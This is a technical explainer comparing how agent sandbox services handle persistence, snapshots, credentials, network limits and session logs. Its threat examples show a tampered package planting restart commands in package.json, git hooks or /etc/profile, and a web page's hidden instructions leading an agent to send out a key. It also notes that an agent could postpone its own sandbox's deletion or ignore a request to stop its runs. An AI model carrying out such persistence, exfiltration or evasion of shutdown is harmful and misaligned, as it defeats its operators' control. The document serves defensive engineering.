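E2B's retention rules have changed several times. During the beta, E2B's *Sandbox persistence* gave 30 days as the longest pause. E2B later removed that limit and kept paused sandboxes until the customer killed them. That is still the default, but customers can now set a retention period of 1 hour to 100 years for each sandbox. E2B deletes the sandbox once it has stayed paused and unused for that long. The setting is easy to miss because E2B still says on its persistence page that no automatic deletion option exists.

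E2B sets no limit on how long it keeps paused sandboxes, and customers have little reason to notice old ones. It doesn't charge for compute while a sandbox is paused, and paused sandboxes don't count towards the number a customer may run at once. A company running 100 sandboxes could have thousands of paused ones that contain old software and perhaps keys in memory.

Records of when a sandbox started, paused or resumed disappear much sooner, after seven days by default, according to E2B's *Monitor sandbox lifecycle events*. A customer who finds a paused sandbox months later may have no record of why it exists unless they kept their own. Companies that don't need indefinite pauses should set a retention period on every sandbox, perhaps a few weeks for jobs that wait for human approval.

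### Keeping a suspect machine for examination

Pausing a sandbox is useful after a suspected attack because it stops the attacker's program and saves evidence that exists only in memory, such as the program itself or the data it had collected. Killing the sandbox would destroy that evidence.

If automatic resumption is on, a request to a paused sandbox's public address wakes it, even after a manual pause, and an attacker could send that request. Pausing without saving memory prevents this, since traffic cannot wake such a sandbox, but it also discards any evidence in memory.

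A better approach is to take a snapshot and then kill the original sandbox. According to E2B, snapshots remain after the original is gone. The sandbox runs again briefly between the two steps, which gives the attacker a little more time, but once it is killed, no web request can restart it.

If the investigator starts a new sandbox from a full snapshot, the malicious process starts running again, so the investigator should first revoke any credentials it may hold. If the sandbox is only paused, the investigator can reboot it and look at the files without restarting the old processes. A reboot loses any writes that hadn't reached the disk, as a power cut would, and those may include the attacker's most recent changes. If the rebooted sandbox times out without being paused, it reverts to the saved state with the original memory intact, which helps an investigator even though it is a nuisance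 when removing malware.

### Starting several sandboxes from one snapshot

E2B can also snapshot a sandbox's files and memory, and the customer can start many new sandboxes from that snapshot at any later time. The original sandbox pauses briefly while E2B takes the snapshot and then continues.

E2B's *Sandbox forking* describes a single call that takes the snapshot and starts up to 100 copies. Each copy has its own ID and a default timeout of five minutes. The original keeps its ID and expiry time, but its connections drop. If some copies fail to start, the customer still gets the others.

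In the repair job, the developer could fork the sandbox after the agent has installed everything and found the fault, then try a different repair in each copy. Every copy would start with the test server running, but also with any key or malicious process in the original's memory. Killing the original wouldn't stop the copies. The copies may also generate the same "random" numbers and identifiers.

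E2B suggests using snapshots to share one user's environment with others. If that user logged in to a service during setup, the others might receive the login too. E2B recommends templates, which build sandboxes from written instructions, when every sandbox should start from a known state. A template is safer to share, as long as nobody has put a key in it, because it doesn't capture what a user was doing.

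### Google's 14-day expiry

Google Cloud's *Code Execution* describes a sandbox that also keeps its memory between uses, so an agent can load a dataset in one call and analyse it in the next. Google keeps this state for a period the customer can configure, up to 14 days. The memory of a forgotten Google sandbox therefore expires, along with any secrets it held, while a forgotten E2B sandbox stays in storage by default.

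An E2B customer could set a 14-day retention period, but that measures how long the sandbox stays paused. A sandbox that was resumed every few days would presumably never reach 14 days, so the setting doesn't replace a limit on total age.

Google's sandbox is also more restricted while it runs. It has no network access, customers can't install their own libraries, and each request or response can carry at most 100 megabytes of files. Malicious code can't contact an attacker directly, though it can still put misleading text in the output that the agent reads. The repair job would be awkward to run there because the agent couldn't download the repository or install missing packages. Google presents the service as a tool for work such as financial calculations and data analysis. For those tasks, the expiry is usually a minor problem because the agent can upload the data and run the code again.

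## Vercel, Cloudflare and Kubernetes: named sandboxes that outlast their sessions

Vercel and Cloudflare can save a sandbox's files but not its memory, so a returning sandbox has its old name and files on a newly booted machine. In a resumed E2B sandbox, by contrast, programs continue from where they stopped. Kubernetes Agent Sandbox, an open-source project for organisations that run their own clusters of machines, also gives each sandbox a lasting name and, optionally, lasting storage. A fresh boot removes any program an attacker left running but not the files the attacker changed, and anyone who reaches the sandbox by its name gets those files too.

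### Vercel: one name, many boots

Between sessions, a Vercel sandbox is only a name, a configuration and saved files. Each session boots a virtual machine from those files. The limits below come from Sabic's *How Vercel Sandbox duration and persistence work*, a guide that Vercel last updated on 29 June 2026.

| | Hobby plan | Pro and Enterprise plans |
|---|---|---|
| Default length of a session | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
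| Longest session a customer can set | 45 minutes | 24 hours |

The timeout runs whether or not the agent is busy. The customer's program can check how many milliseconds remain and add more time, up to the plan's maximum. By default, Vercel would stop the repair job's machine at 2:05 p.m. on Monday, as E2B would, but Vercel would save the files first.

If the harness then sends a command to the stopped sandbox, Vercel's developer kit boots a new session and retries the command. This is convenient for a job that needs six minutes, but the timeout can't stop a runaway agent as long as the harness keeps sending commands. The 24-hour maximum, like AgentCore's `maxLifetime`, limits how long one process can run. A customer who wants to limit the whole job has to add up the running time of its sessions in their own program.

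Vercel's kit saves the files, including installed packages, each time a session stops. The next boot loads them and reapplies the sandbox's configuration. Customers can also supply two functions, `onCreate` and `onResume`. `onCreate` runs once, when the sandbox is created, and suits tasks such as copying the repository. `onResume` runs at the start of every session and suits tasks such as starting the test server, which shuts down when a session stops. If a customer sets `persistent: false`, Vercel discards the files when the session stops.

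If a session ends unexpectedly, the next one continues from the last snapshot, according to Sabic. Edits made after that snapshot may be missing, so an agent in a long session should periodically push its work to a repository.

A Pro customer could keep the test server up overnight by leaving the repair job's session open from 2 p.m. on Monday to 10 a.m. on Tuesday, which is 20 hours and within the limit. Vercel charges for the processor only while code is using it, but for memory as long as the session runs. The customer would therefore pay for 20 hours of memory, compared with three if the session stopped at 4 p.m. and a new one started at 9 a.m.

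### A planted file and a running process

Suppose the customer sets a three-hour timeout, and at 2:20 p.m. on Monday the agent installs a package that an attacker has tampered with. The package's installer starts a process that copies source code to an outside address. It also edits `package.json`, a file in the repository that lists the project's commands, so that the `dev` command will start the process again.

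In Sabic's sample code, `onResume` runs `npm run dev`, which runs whatever command `package.json` lists under "dev". The attacker can't change `onResume` from inside the sandbox, because that function is in the customer's own program, but they can change `package.json`.

| Time | Planted line in `package.json` | Malicious process |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 2:20 p.m. | On disk | Running |
| Monday, 4 p.m.: the harness stops the session | Saved in the snapshot | Ends with the machine |
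| Tuesday, 9 a.m.: a new session boots | Back on disk | Absent |
| Seconds later: `onResume` runs `npm run dev` | Executed | Running again |

Removing `npm run dev` from `onResume` might only keep the process from restarting until the agent ran the tests at 9:05. An attacker can plant a command in other places, and the agent's normal work would trigger many of them. Git runs scripts in the repository's hooks folder when someone commits a change, and a test suite runs the code in its test files.

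Git would show the developer that `package.json` was modified, but it doesn't list changes to its own hooks folder, and most projects set it to ignore the folder of installed packages, where the tampered code is. It's safer to create a new sandbox, copy the repository from its original source, and add only the agent's edits after a person has read them.

Restoring a snapshot from before 2:20 p.m. would also work if one exists. Sabic suggests keeping only the latest snapshot for sandboxes that resume often, to limit storage costs, but then the snapshot from 4 p.m. on Monday would replace any clean one. Vercel's drives are separate disks that several sandboxes can use. They need similar care because a file planted on a drive can reach every sandbox that mounts it.

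Saving only files has advantages over saving memory. A key that the agent loaded for one call and never wrote to disk disappears when the sandbox stops, whereas E2B's saved memory might contain it for months. An attacker who wants to return has to leave something on disk, where a scan might find it. The disadvantage is that investigators lose whatever existed only in memory, such as a malicious process's list of stolen files.

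A timeout can also interrupt a command that is still running. Before Git changes its index, the list of files for the next commit, it creates a lock file to keep other Git commands out, and it deletes that file when it finishes. If the session times out in between, the snapshot can include the lock but not the program that would have removed it. On Tuesday, commits would fail, and the agent would have to work out that nothing was using the repository. With a full memory snapshot, the interrupted command would have resumed and finished.

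### Cloudflare: a name that can lead to an empty machine

Cloudflare's customers control sandboxes from a Worker, a program that runs on Cloudflare's network and handles the application's traffic. The Worker requests a sandbox by name, and Cloudflare sends the request to the machine with that name or starts one if none is running. Cloudflare and InfoQ call these machines containers, but Cloudflare's *Start a sandbox and run untrusted or generated code* describes each as a microVM with its own kernel.

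In 0.x, the older version of Cloudflare's developer kit, a container stops by default after ten minutes without activity and loses all its files and processes, according to the documentation. The next request reaches a new, empty container under the same name. Cloudflare's April 2026 announcement of general availability could therefore mislead a developer who has used E2B, because it called the sandbox "persistent" and said that it sleeps when idle and wakes when it receives a request. If the repair job waited overnight on the 0.x defaults, the agent would return to a working sandbox with no repository in it. For this reason, Cloudflare tells developers to check that the files they need exist before using them.

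Developers on 0.x can set `keepAlive`, which sends a signal every 30 seconds so that the container never counts as idle. They must then remember to switch it off or destroy the sandbox. Cloudflare warned in a draft of its documentation that even with `keepAlive`, the container can still be replaced after a failure.

Cloudflare's *Changelog* announces version 1.0, which leaves much more of this work to the developer. The developer writes a class for a Durable Object, a named program instance with its own storage, and that class starts and stops the container directly.

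| | Version 0.x | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to stop an idle container | After 10 minutes by default | The developer's class |
| Files after a stop | Lost unless the developer made a backup | Lost unless the developer made a snapshot |
| Saved copy | Chosen directories, kept for 3 days by default | The container's whole filesystem |
| Status | Bug and security fixes until 31 December 2026 | Current, with snapshots in public beta |

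Cloudflare's *Backups* gives the three-day default for 0.x. According to Alchemy's *Cloudflare.Containers reference*, which is third-party documentation, a version 1.0 snapshot expires after 30 days without a restore and leaves out memory, processes and any other storage attached to the container.

To carry the repair job overnight on version 1.0, the developer's class has to take a snapshot while the container is running and store the snapshot's ID. On Tuesday, the class passes that ID to the command that starts the container. If the container stops before the class takes the snapshot, Monday's edits are lost.

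Each snapshot also stays fixed after it is taken. If the agent finishes its repair on Tuesday but the class doesn't take another snapshot before the container stops, restarting from the stored ID brings back Monday's unfinished version. Vercel's kit prevents this by default because it saves the files at every stop.

The inactivity timeout in Cloudflare's sample agent keeps the container running for ten minutes after the agent becomes inactive, so that the files are still there when the user sends another message. According to Cloudflare's *Sandbox*, a Durable Object loses this setting when it restarts, so the sample sets it again each time the object starts. A developer who left out that step could lose the files sooner than expected.

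The same sample runs each of the agent's commands through a login shell, which first reads start-up files such as `/etc/profile`. If an attacker added a line to one of those files on Monday and the class restored Monday's snapshot, the line would run before every command the agent ran from Tuesday on. After 60 seconds, the sample ends a command and every process it started, but the next command would run the line again. Without a snapshot, the line would have disappeared with the rest of the files, so a developer who doesn't need Monday's work is safer letting Cloudflare discard it.

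Snapshots restore fast enough to be useful even for short breaks. InfoQ (2026) reports Cloudflare's finding that one project took 30 seconds to copy and install from scratch, but two seconds to restore from a backup. Developers can also start several sandboxes from one snapshot.

### Terminal sessions share one machine

In version 0.x, Cloudflare's sessions are shells that share one sandbox's files and processes. Cloudflare says they "are not a security boundary between users" and recommends a separate sandbox for each user. If Alice and Bob had sessions in one sandbox, Bob's agent could change Alice's test files or stop her server.

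Cloudflare also recommends using sessions to keep an agent's credentials separate from the application it writes. Its sample gives an API key to the coding agent's session and starts the finished application in another session without the key. This prevents the application from receiving the key by accident, but it wouldn't stop malicious code from finding it, because Linux lets a process with root privileges read the environment variables of other processes on the machine. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* warns that all the code in a sandbox can read any value that enters it, including environment variables. A developer who runs code from strangers should assume this is true even when using separate sessions.

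Separate Linux accounts don't solve the problem either. Cloudflare explains that all processes in a deployed sandbox have the same powers as root, so file permissions don't restrict any of them.

Sessions can lead to lost files even with only one user. If a command refers to a session that doesn't exist, Cloudflare creates one with default settings and runs the command in the `/workspace` folder. Suppose a developer deletes a session that was working in a folder of temporary files, then later sends it a command to remove everything in the current folder. The command would run in `/workspace` and could delete the repository.

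Cloudflare has also deprecated the default session, in which a change of folder in one command carried over to the next. It found that this confused agents and caused hard-to-trace bugs. Developers who used `createSession()` have to change those calls when they move to version 1.0, according to Cloudflare's *Migrate from Sandbox SDK 0.x*. The warning about sharing also applies to version 1.0, since processes in one container still run on the same Linux system.

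### Adding credentials outside the sandbox

An agent often needs a credential, such as a token for fetching a private repository. The easy way to supply the token is to include it in the repository's address. Git then writes that address to `.git/config`, where any code in the sandbox can read it, including code from a package that the tests load. A snapshot saves the file, so every restore brings back the token.

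In April 2026, Cloudflare added a way to avoid this, described in *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes*. It uses an outbound handler, which is the developer's code running outside the sandbox to intercept the sandbox's web requests.

1. The agent asks for the private repository without sending a token.
2. The handler receives the request and checks it against the developer's rules.
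3. The handler adds the token and forwards the request to the site that hosts the repository.
4. The site sends its answer, and the handler passes it back to the agent.

Most sites use HTTPS, which encrypts a request before it leaves the program that made it. The handler can't normally add anything to an encrypted request, so Cloudflare creates a certificate authority for each sandbox, which issues digital certificates that programs in the sandbox trust by default. This lets Cloudflare answer in the site's place, decrypt the request, and pass it to the handler, which makes its own encrypted connection to the real site. Cloudflare says that the authority's private key stays outside the sandbox and that no two sandboxes share one.

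A handler can look up a different token for each sandbox, so two users' agents can send identical requests and each get access only to its own user's repositories. If the developer replaces a token, the next request uses the new one without a restart.

As with Anthropic's proxy, the agent can still use the token for whatever the handler allows. Cloudflare's basic sample adds a token to every GitHub request, whether it reads a file or deletes a repository. Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* includes a sample that allows only read requests. The repair job would need something in between, such as permission to push to one branch of one repository.

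The protection depends partly on the settings. If the sandbox's general Internet access is on, connections that the handler doesn't intercept go straight out, so Cloudflare recommends leaving that access off, which is the default in version 1.0. Developers should add credentials only to HTTPS requests, because a token on an unencrypted request would cross the Internet in readable form. A site that repeats a request's headers in its response, as some debugging pages do, would also expose the token.

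Developers can change the rules while a sandbox is running. In one of Cloudflare's samples, the sandbox can reach GitHub and a package registry during installation and loses all web access afterwards. This would stop the malicious process in the Vercel example from sending code anywhere after installation. The process could still send code during installation if a permitted site accepted uploads.

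Vercel has a similar feature. The customer lists the sites that need a credential, and the firewall adds it in a header after the request leaves the virtual machine. If the agent has already set that header, the firewall replaces its value.

### Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs containers across a cluster of machines. Users declare what they want to run, such as three copies of a web server, and programs called controllers start or stop containers until the cluster matches. Each container runs in a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts and stops.

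Kubernetes normally treats copies of a program as interchangeable, but an agent needs to return to one particular machine with its own files. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* describes four types of declaration that deal with this mismatch.

| Resource | What it declares |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | One pod with a stable hostname and, optionally, persistent storage |
| SandboxTemplate | Reusable settings for many sandboxes |
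| SandboxClaim | A request for one sandbox based on a template |
| SandboxWarmPool | A supply of pods that are already running |

A company's infrastructure team might write a template with the tools for its projects, and developers could then claim sandboxes without knowing the settings. If the team also keeps a warm pool, a new claim can get a pod in milliseconds instead of waiting for one to start. The company pays for the waiting pods, which use memory before anyone needs them. Because the pods start before anyone knows who will claim them, the user's files and permissions have to be added afterwards.

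A minimal declaration for the repair job would specify an image with the project's tools, storage for the repository, and a time after which the sandbox should be deleted, perhaps seven days. Several components would have to enforce the settings around it.

| Setting | Component that enforces it |
|---|---|
| One pod with a fixed hostname | Sandbox controller |
| Deletion after seven days | Sandbox controller |
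| Pausing, and resuming on a new connection | Sandbox controller |
| Isolation with gVisor | gVisor, on the machine that runs the pod |
| Connections only to approved addresses | The cluster's network software |
| Permission to create or change sandboxes | The Kubernetes API server |

In Kubernetes, a team can schedule a sandbox's deletion in advance, which is a stricter limit than Vercel's timeout because the timeout ends only one run of the sandbox. Vercel deletes a snapshot 30 days after its last use by default, so a sandbox that somebody resumes every week could last for years. A team that schedules deletion in Kubernetes should check that the stored files are deleted too, since Kubernetes can keep a disk after deleting the pod that used it.

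The Sandbox controller runs in the organisation's own cluster. If the controller has crashed when the seven days are up, the sandbox remains until the controller recovers. An agent with permission to change Sandbox declarations could also postpone the deletion of its own sandbox, so the team should keep cluster credentials out of the pod.

According to the Kubernetes overview, pausing a sandbox keeps its "state intact", but the overview doesn't specify whether that includes memory. Stopping an ordinary pod ends its processes, so developers can count on getting back only the files in persistent storage unless their cluster can save more. The Kubernetes documentation describes a separate feature for Google's Kubernetes service with gVisor that lets a program snapshot and suspend a sandbox between a user's messages.

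As with E2B, a network connection can wake a paused sandbox, so a team that pauses a suspicious one should also block its traffic.

The strength of Agent Sandbox's isolation depends on the runtime the team chooses. The team can use gVisor, or Kata Containers, which runs each pod in a small virtual machine, but it can also use standard containers that share the host's kernel. Two companies could therefore use the same declaration and have very different protection against an escape.

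### When a name gives someone the wrong files

All these products let a program return to a sandbox by name, which is useful only if the name leads to the right person's work. Like AWS, Cloudflare tells developers to verify each user's identity and derive the sandbox name from it. For brevity, the example code in Cloudflare's how-to guides takes the name from the web address instead. If a developer copied that code into a real product, a user could change "alice" to "bob" in the address and open Bob's files.

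Names can also collide without an attack. One of Cloudflare's suggested patterns for naming build sandboxes combines the repository's name with a commit ID. This works well inside one team, but on a public service, two customers who built the same commit would get the same sandbox, and the second could find the first's unpublished edits or a token in `.git/config`.

Vercel's `getOrCreate` makes such a collision hard to notice. It creates a new sandbox if the name is free and resumes the old one if it isn't, and the program continues either way. `onCreate` doesn't run for an existing sandbox, so a developer who expects it to prepare clean files won't get them the second time the name is used.

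The same risk exists in Kubernetes if an application uses one persistent sandbox for several people. Cluster permissions can stop one team from changing another's declarations, but customers who visit the company's website usually have no identity in the cluster, so the application has to decide which hostnames each customer may reach.

User names are a poor basis for sandbox names because companies reuse them. If J. Smith leaves and another J. Smith joins, the newcomer could inherit the old sandbox. Naming the sandbox after a permanent account number avoids this.

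Even with one sandbox per user, a user's tasks can affect each other. If a developer asks an agent to examine a stranger's repository on Monday and to work on the employer's private code in the same sandbox on Tuesday, a script the stranger planted in the repository could read the private code. Combining the account number with a task ID would put Tuesday's work in a fresh sandbox, but the tools would have to be reinstalled or restored from a snapshot taken before either task began.

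Deleting the sandbox when a task ends means no one can reuse it, but the developer also has to deal with its saved copies. For example, a new sandbox with a different name can start from a Cloudflare snapshot and contain the earlier user's files.

| Left to the developer | Vercel | Cloudflare 1.0 | Kubernetes Agent Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping files | Nothing by default; the kit saves them at each stop | Take a snapshot before each stop | Attach persistent storage |
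| Restarting programs | Write an `onResume` function | Start them from the class | Include them in the pod's start-up command |
| Limiting the whole job | Count sessions or hours | Decide when the class stops the container for good | Set scheduled deletion |
| Keeping credentials out | List the sites that need them | Write an outbound handler | Provide a proxy or similar service |
| Matching users to names | Check identity in the application | Check identity in the Worker | Check identity in the application |

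## Claude Managed Agents and the OpenAI Agents API: sessions kept outside the sandbox

A sandbox from E2B or Vercel can keep an agent's files, but the customer still has to run the harness and store the conversation. Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI's Agents API, both in beta in late 2026, do both on the provider's servers. The commands run in a sandbox that either the provider or the customer supplies, so the session's record can remain after the sandbox's files are gone.

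### Why Anthropic took the harness out of the container

Anthropic's first design lost the session whenever its container failed, and containers that stopped responding were hard to diagnose. Engineers could watch a session only through its event stream, where a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a shell inside the container. Because the container often also held customer data, Anthropic concluded that it essentially had no way to debug these sessions.

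The harness was also designed as if everything the agent worked on would be in the same container. Customers who wanted the agent to use machines on a private network had to link that network to Anthropic's or run the harness on their own machines. In every session, the model couldn't begin until the container had started, even if the agent never ran a command. By Anthropic's own measurements, moving the harness out of the container cut the median wait for the first output by roughly 60% and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%.

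In the current design, the harness writes each event to the session's log as it works and keeps no other state that it would need after a crash. Suppose it crashes at 3 p.m. on Monday, after the agent in the repair job has edited three of its four files.

1. Anthropic starts a new harness with the session's ID, using a call named `wake`.
2. The new harness fetches the log with `getSession`.
3. It rebuilds the conversation from the log, including the developer's request and the commands run so far.
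4. It continues from the last recorded event. The sandbox is separate and still has the three edited files.

If the sandbox crashes instead, the log survives, but the agent may have to repeat any edits that existed only in the old container.

The log also holds more than fits in the model's context window. In a long job, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. The original events stay in the log, and the harness can fetch them by position, for instance to reread what led up to an edit. Keeping the original events also helps investigators, because a summary might omit an important command.

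### Where Anthropic holds credentials

Anthropic stores the credentials it keeps out of the sandbox in a vault. When the agent calls an outside tool through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools), the call goes to Anthropic's proxy with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the real credential from the vault and calls the tool, so the harness never has the credential either. Customers choose the vaults when they create the session, according to Anthropic's *Start a session*, and Anthropic renews login tokens that expire.

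For Git, Anthropic uses the repository's token to copy the repository into the new sandbox, and sets up the connection so that the agent can push and pull without handling the token. Anthropic's engineers also considered leaving tokens with narrower permissions in the container. They judged that this would depend on guessing what a model can't do with a limited token, and that the guess would become less accurate as models improved.

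The vault doesn't protect a key that the customer puts in the sandbox some other way, such as in a configuration file. The network rules determine how easily that key could be sent out of the sandbox. These rules are part of what Anthropic calls an environment, a reusable configuration used to build a fresh container for each session.

Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* lists unrestricted networking as the default for configurations created through the API, which lets code reach any site not on a general safety blocklist. Shell commands also run without approval by default, so a malicious instruction on a web page could lead the agent to send out the key before anyone noticed.

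The stricter mode, `limited`, allows access only to sites the customer permits. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* describes one switch that opens the common package registries together with GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. The repair job would need some of these, but a tampered package could use the same access to upload stolen code to an attacker's GitHub account. A customer who leaves the switch off can permit only the registry the project needs, although Anthropic then rejects any configuration that preinstalls packages.

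### Session statuses and changes to a session

Anthropic's *Session operations* lists four statuses.

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `idle` | The agent is waiting for a message or an approval, or has finished its task |
| `running` | The agent is working |
| `rescheduling` | A temporary error occurred and Anthropic is retrying |
| `terminated` | An unrecoverable error ended the session, or the customer archived it |

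A session goes idle when it completes its work. Anthropic's *List Events* instead attributes termination to "an error or completion", and a developer who relied on that wording might write a program that waits for a `terminated` status that never comes. An idle session may also have unfinished work, because agents can start background jobs, called workflow runs, that can still be open.

The repair job would run from 2 p.m. to 4 p.m. on Monday, sit idle overnight, and resume at 9 a.m. on Tuesday. Anthropic charges for runtime only while a session is active, so the 17 idle hours would add nothing to the runtime charge.

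While a session is idle and has no open workflow run, the customer can change its tools, its MCP servers and the rules on which actions need approval. Changes apply only to that session and take effect on the next turn. A new list of tools replaces the old one, so sending only the tool to be added removes all the others. The model, the configured system prompt and the skills (packaged instructions for particular kinds of work) stay fixed for the session's life, though some models accept extra system-level messages during the session. A customer who set a spending budget when creating the session can also change or remove that budget.

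These fixed parts make it easier to tell later which model and instructions produced an action. Anthropic numbers each version of an agent, and every session's data includes the version it started from. A customer can override parts of that version for one session, so an investigator should read the configuration in the session itself.

Anthropic doesn't keep versions of the sandbox configuration and advises teams to keep their own record. Without one, if a colleague loosened the network rules on Tuesday evening, nobody could tell on Friday which sites the repair job had been allowed to reach.

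### Interrupting, archiving and deleting a Claude session

An interrupt stops the agent and returns the session to idle, with its history intact. The customer can then send new instructions, or archive or delete the session. Anthropic doesn't let customers archive or delete a session while it is running. Customers who only want to redirect the agent can send it a message while it works, according to Anthropic's *Session event stream*.

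An interrupt does not end a workflow run. Anthropic tells customers to send a message asking the agent to stop its runs, or to wait for them to end. The message is a weak control over a misbehaving agent because it works only if the agent obeys. Archiving the session might end the run, or Anthropic might reject the request with an error. If the agent may be under an attacker's influence, the customer should also revoke its credentials at the services that issued them, which does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

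Archiving a session blocks new events and keeps its history. If the finished repair job were archived, the colleague could still read the record on Friday, but no one could add to it.

Deleting a session permanently removes its record, events and sandbox, including every file the agent produced. Files the customer uploaded separately stay, as do agents, sandbox configurations, vaults and memory stores. A file the agent writes at the end can take a few seconds to appear in the session's file list. A program that downloads the listed files and immediately deletes the session could lose that last file, which may well be the finished report.

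### How long Claude's sandbox lasts

When a session goes idle, Anthropic saves a checkpoint of the container so that the agent can continue later. Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* specifies up to 8 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk, but no lifetime. *Claude Managed Agents Sessions* gives a lifetime of 30 days, but it is a set of second-hand personal notes, so a customer who depends on the figure should confirm it with Anthropic.

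According to the notes, the 30 days run from the sandbox's creation, so a session that started on 1 September would lose its sandbox around 1 October even if the agent had worked in it every day. AgentCore's session storage, by contrast, lasts until 14 days have passed without a request. The notes describe the saved state as files and installed packages, so a running test server may not be restored.

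A session resumed after the 30 days keeps its whole conversation but gets a fresh sandbox. The agent may try to run tests on files that no longer exist. It can recover easily if it pushed its work to a repository, but it may waste time looking for a fault in the code when the cause is an empty disk. The application could check the sandbox's age before resuming the session and, if the 30 days have passed, tell the agent to copy the repository again.

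A fixed lifetime also removes any files an attacker left on the machine, whereas an E2B sandbox could keep them for years. But the conversation log remains, so if the agent read a web page with hidden instructions, the harness may show them to the model again months later. After a suspected attack, it's safer to start a new session than to resume the old one on a new machine.

### OpenAI's hosted sandbox

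The Agents API runs the harness from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI defines a session as "a durable instance of an agent" and treats the sandbox as optional. A session can last longer than the machine that runs its commands, so the customer can still read its messages and tool calls after that machine is gone.

If OpenAI supplies the sandbox, the main limit is a one-hour inactivity timeout, which customers can't change. OpenAI sends signals called keep-alives that mark a connected sandbox as in use, even between turns. It can delete the sandbox once both activity and keep-alives have stopped for an hour. The sandbox may or may not still exist several hours after the agent's last command, so customers can't rely on the timeout to preserve files or to end a malicious process.

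The documented way to remove the sandbox sooner is to delete the session, which also loses the record. To stop only the current work, the customer can cancel the active turn. If the customer just closes the event stream, the agent keeps working unobserved.

When a turn completes, OpenAI publishes fixed copies of the files in `/workspace/outputs`, and customers can still download these copies after the sandbox expires. In the repair job, the agent should save its edits there as a patch (a file that lists the changed lines) before it asks its question at 4 p.m. on Monday. If a sandbox has expired, OpenAI advises creating a new session and supplying the inputs again, so on Tuesday the developer could give a new session the repository and the patch. The job would then have two session IDs, and the colleague who investigates on Friday would need both records.

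OpenAI offers three network settings.

| `network.access` | What code in the sandbox can reach |
|---|---|
| `enabled` | Outside addresses in general; the default unless a template sets a policy |
| `restricted` | Only the sites on a list of 1 to 100 exact host names |
| `disabled` | Nothing outside |

The names have to match exactly. An entry for `github.com` doesn't cover `api.github.com`, or another site that GitHub redirects a download to. Anthropic accepts patterns such as `*.example.com`, which are easier to maintain but cover every subdomain, including ones the customer doesn't know about.

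A company can save its settings in a template, and a session that uses the template can't have broader network access than the template allows. For example, if the security team restricts the template to the company's code host, a developer can't open the whole Internet for such a session. A session created without the template gets the `enabled` default, so the company's application should add the template to every session.

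As at Cloudflare, code in the sandbox can read ordinary environment variables, so OpenAI advises customers to keep secrets in a vault outside it.

### Sandboxes the customer runs for OpenAI's agents

Customers can also supply the machine, for example if the agent needs a private network. A program on that machine, the executor, connects out to OpenAI, receives commands and returns their results. OpenAI still runs the harness and keeps the session, while the customer's application has to start, stop and clear the machine.

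If a message arrives and no machine is connected, OpenAI sends the application a request for one and waits up to five minutes. If none connects in time, the message fails, and a machine that connects later doesn't receive it. The application then has to send the message again, but it shouldn't do so while the first attempt is still waiting, because the agent might receive the same task twice.

OpenAI warns that an application that stops the machine to save money shouldn't rely on the session's idle event alone. The event can arrive in the short gap between the machine connecting and the agent starting to work. Suppose the developer in the repair job answers on Tuesday at 9 a.m. (the seconds are illustrative).

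| Time | Event | Effect on an application that stops the machine at every idle event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 | The answer arrives; OpenAI requests a machine | Starts the machine |
| 9:00:20 | The executor connects, which settles the request; OpenAI reports the session as idle | Stops the machine |
| 9:00:21 | The answer starts a new turn | The agent's commands fail |

The application could repeat this every time the developer tried again. OpenAI suggests waiting for a grace period after a turn, cancelling the shutdown if a new connection request or new work arrives, and checking the session's state once more before stopping the machine. An application that can't coordinate these steps should leave the machine running until it reaches the sandbox provider's own limit, such as E2B's 24 hours on the Pro plan.

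A machine can also disconnect mid-turn. The command that was running may fail while OpenAI still marks the turn as completed, and reconnecting doesn't restart a command that was killed. A "completed" turn in the repair job therefore doesn't prove that the tests ran, so the developer has to check the test command's own result.

Each of these sessions has an environment ID, which the executor uses to connect. The ID identifies that connection, not a disk. If Monday's machine is gone and the application starts a new one with the same environment ID, the conversation continues on a machine without Monday's edits. To keep those edits, the customer has to use the sandbox provider's storage or snapshots. With E2B, the application could store the sandbox's own ID next to the session ID and resume that sandbox on Tuesday.

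Cleaning up also depends on the record of which machine belongs to which session, because deleting a session leaves its machine running. OpenAI sends a webhook (an automatic message to the customer's server) when a session fails, but not when one is deleted. If a support worker deletes a session from one program while another program manages the machines, the second program receives no notice. The machine may keep running at the customer's expense, with the user's files still on it, until the provider's timeout ends it. The application should therefore look up the machine before deleting the session and stop it as part of the deletion.

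### What each service records

Anthropic keeps a single log of events, each with a type and a time. OpenAI saves items, such as messages and tool calls, and groups them into turns. It also builds a trace of each turn, showing which step led to which, how long each took and whether it succeeded.

| | Claude Managed Agents | OpenAI Agents API |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Each call and its result | Each call, and its result when available |
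| Work passed to other agents | Events on separate threads | Turns and trace steps labelled by subagent |
| When it is available | During the work | Events during the work; traces after the turn ends |
| Export | JSON from the web console or through the API; OpenTelemetry tracing | Items through the API; traces as OpenTelemetry JSON, if enabled for the organisation |

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring data, which lets a company view traces from several providers in one tool.

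Anthropic's log includes some information about authority. Anthropic's *Reference* says that each call to a built-in or MCP tool carries the result of checking it against the customer's permission rules. If the rules required a person's approval, the log also has an event with the answer, "allow" or "deny", and the time. The event has no field for who answered. In the repair job, the log would show that someone approved a command on Tuesday morning, but the application would have to record that it was the developer.

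This log records when the model was thinking but not its thoughts. Anthropic doesn't save the partial text that users see while the model is writing an answer, and it can replace content with a "redacted" marker when its model policy requires it.

To find out which agent ran a command with OpenAI, an investigator gets the turn's ID from the command and then looks up that turn's subagent ID, which is empty if the main agent ran the command. This matters because a single turn can include many actions. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a real turn that lasted 97 seconds, in which a main agent and two subagents produced 11 groups of model inputs and outputs and made 10 tool calls.

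OpenAI may also shorten a command's output without marking the cut, according to its *Observability and usage* page. If the saved output of a test run lists no failures, any failures may have been in the missing part. If the agent also writes the full test results to the outputs folder, an investigator can compare them with the saved output.

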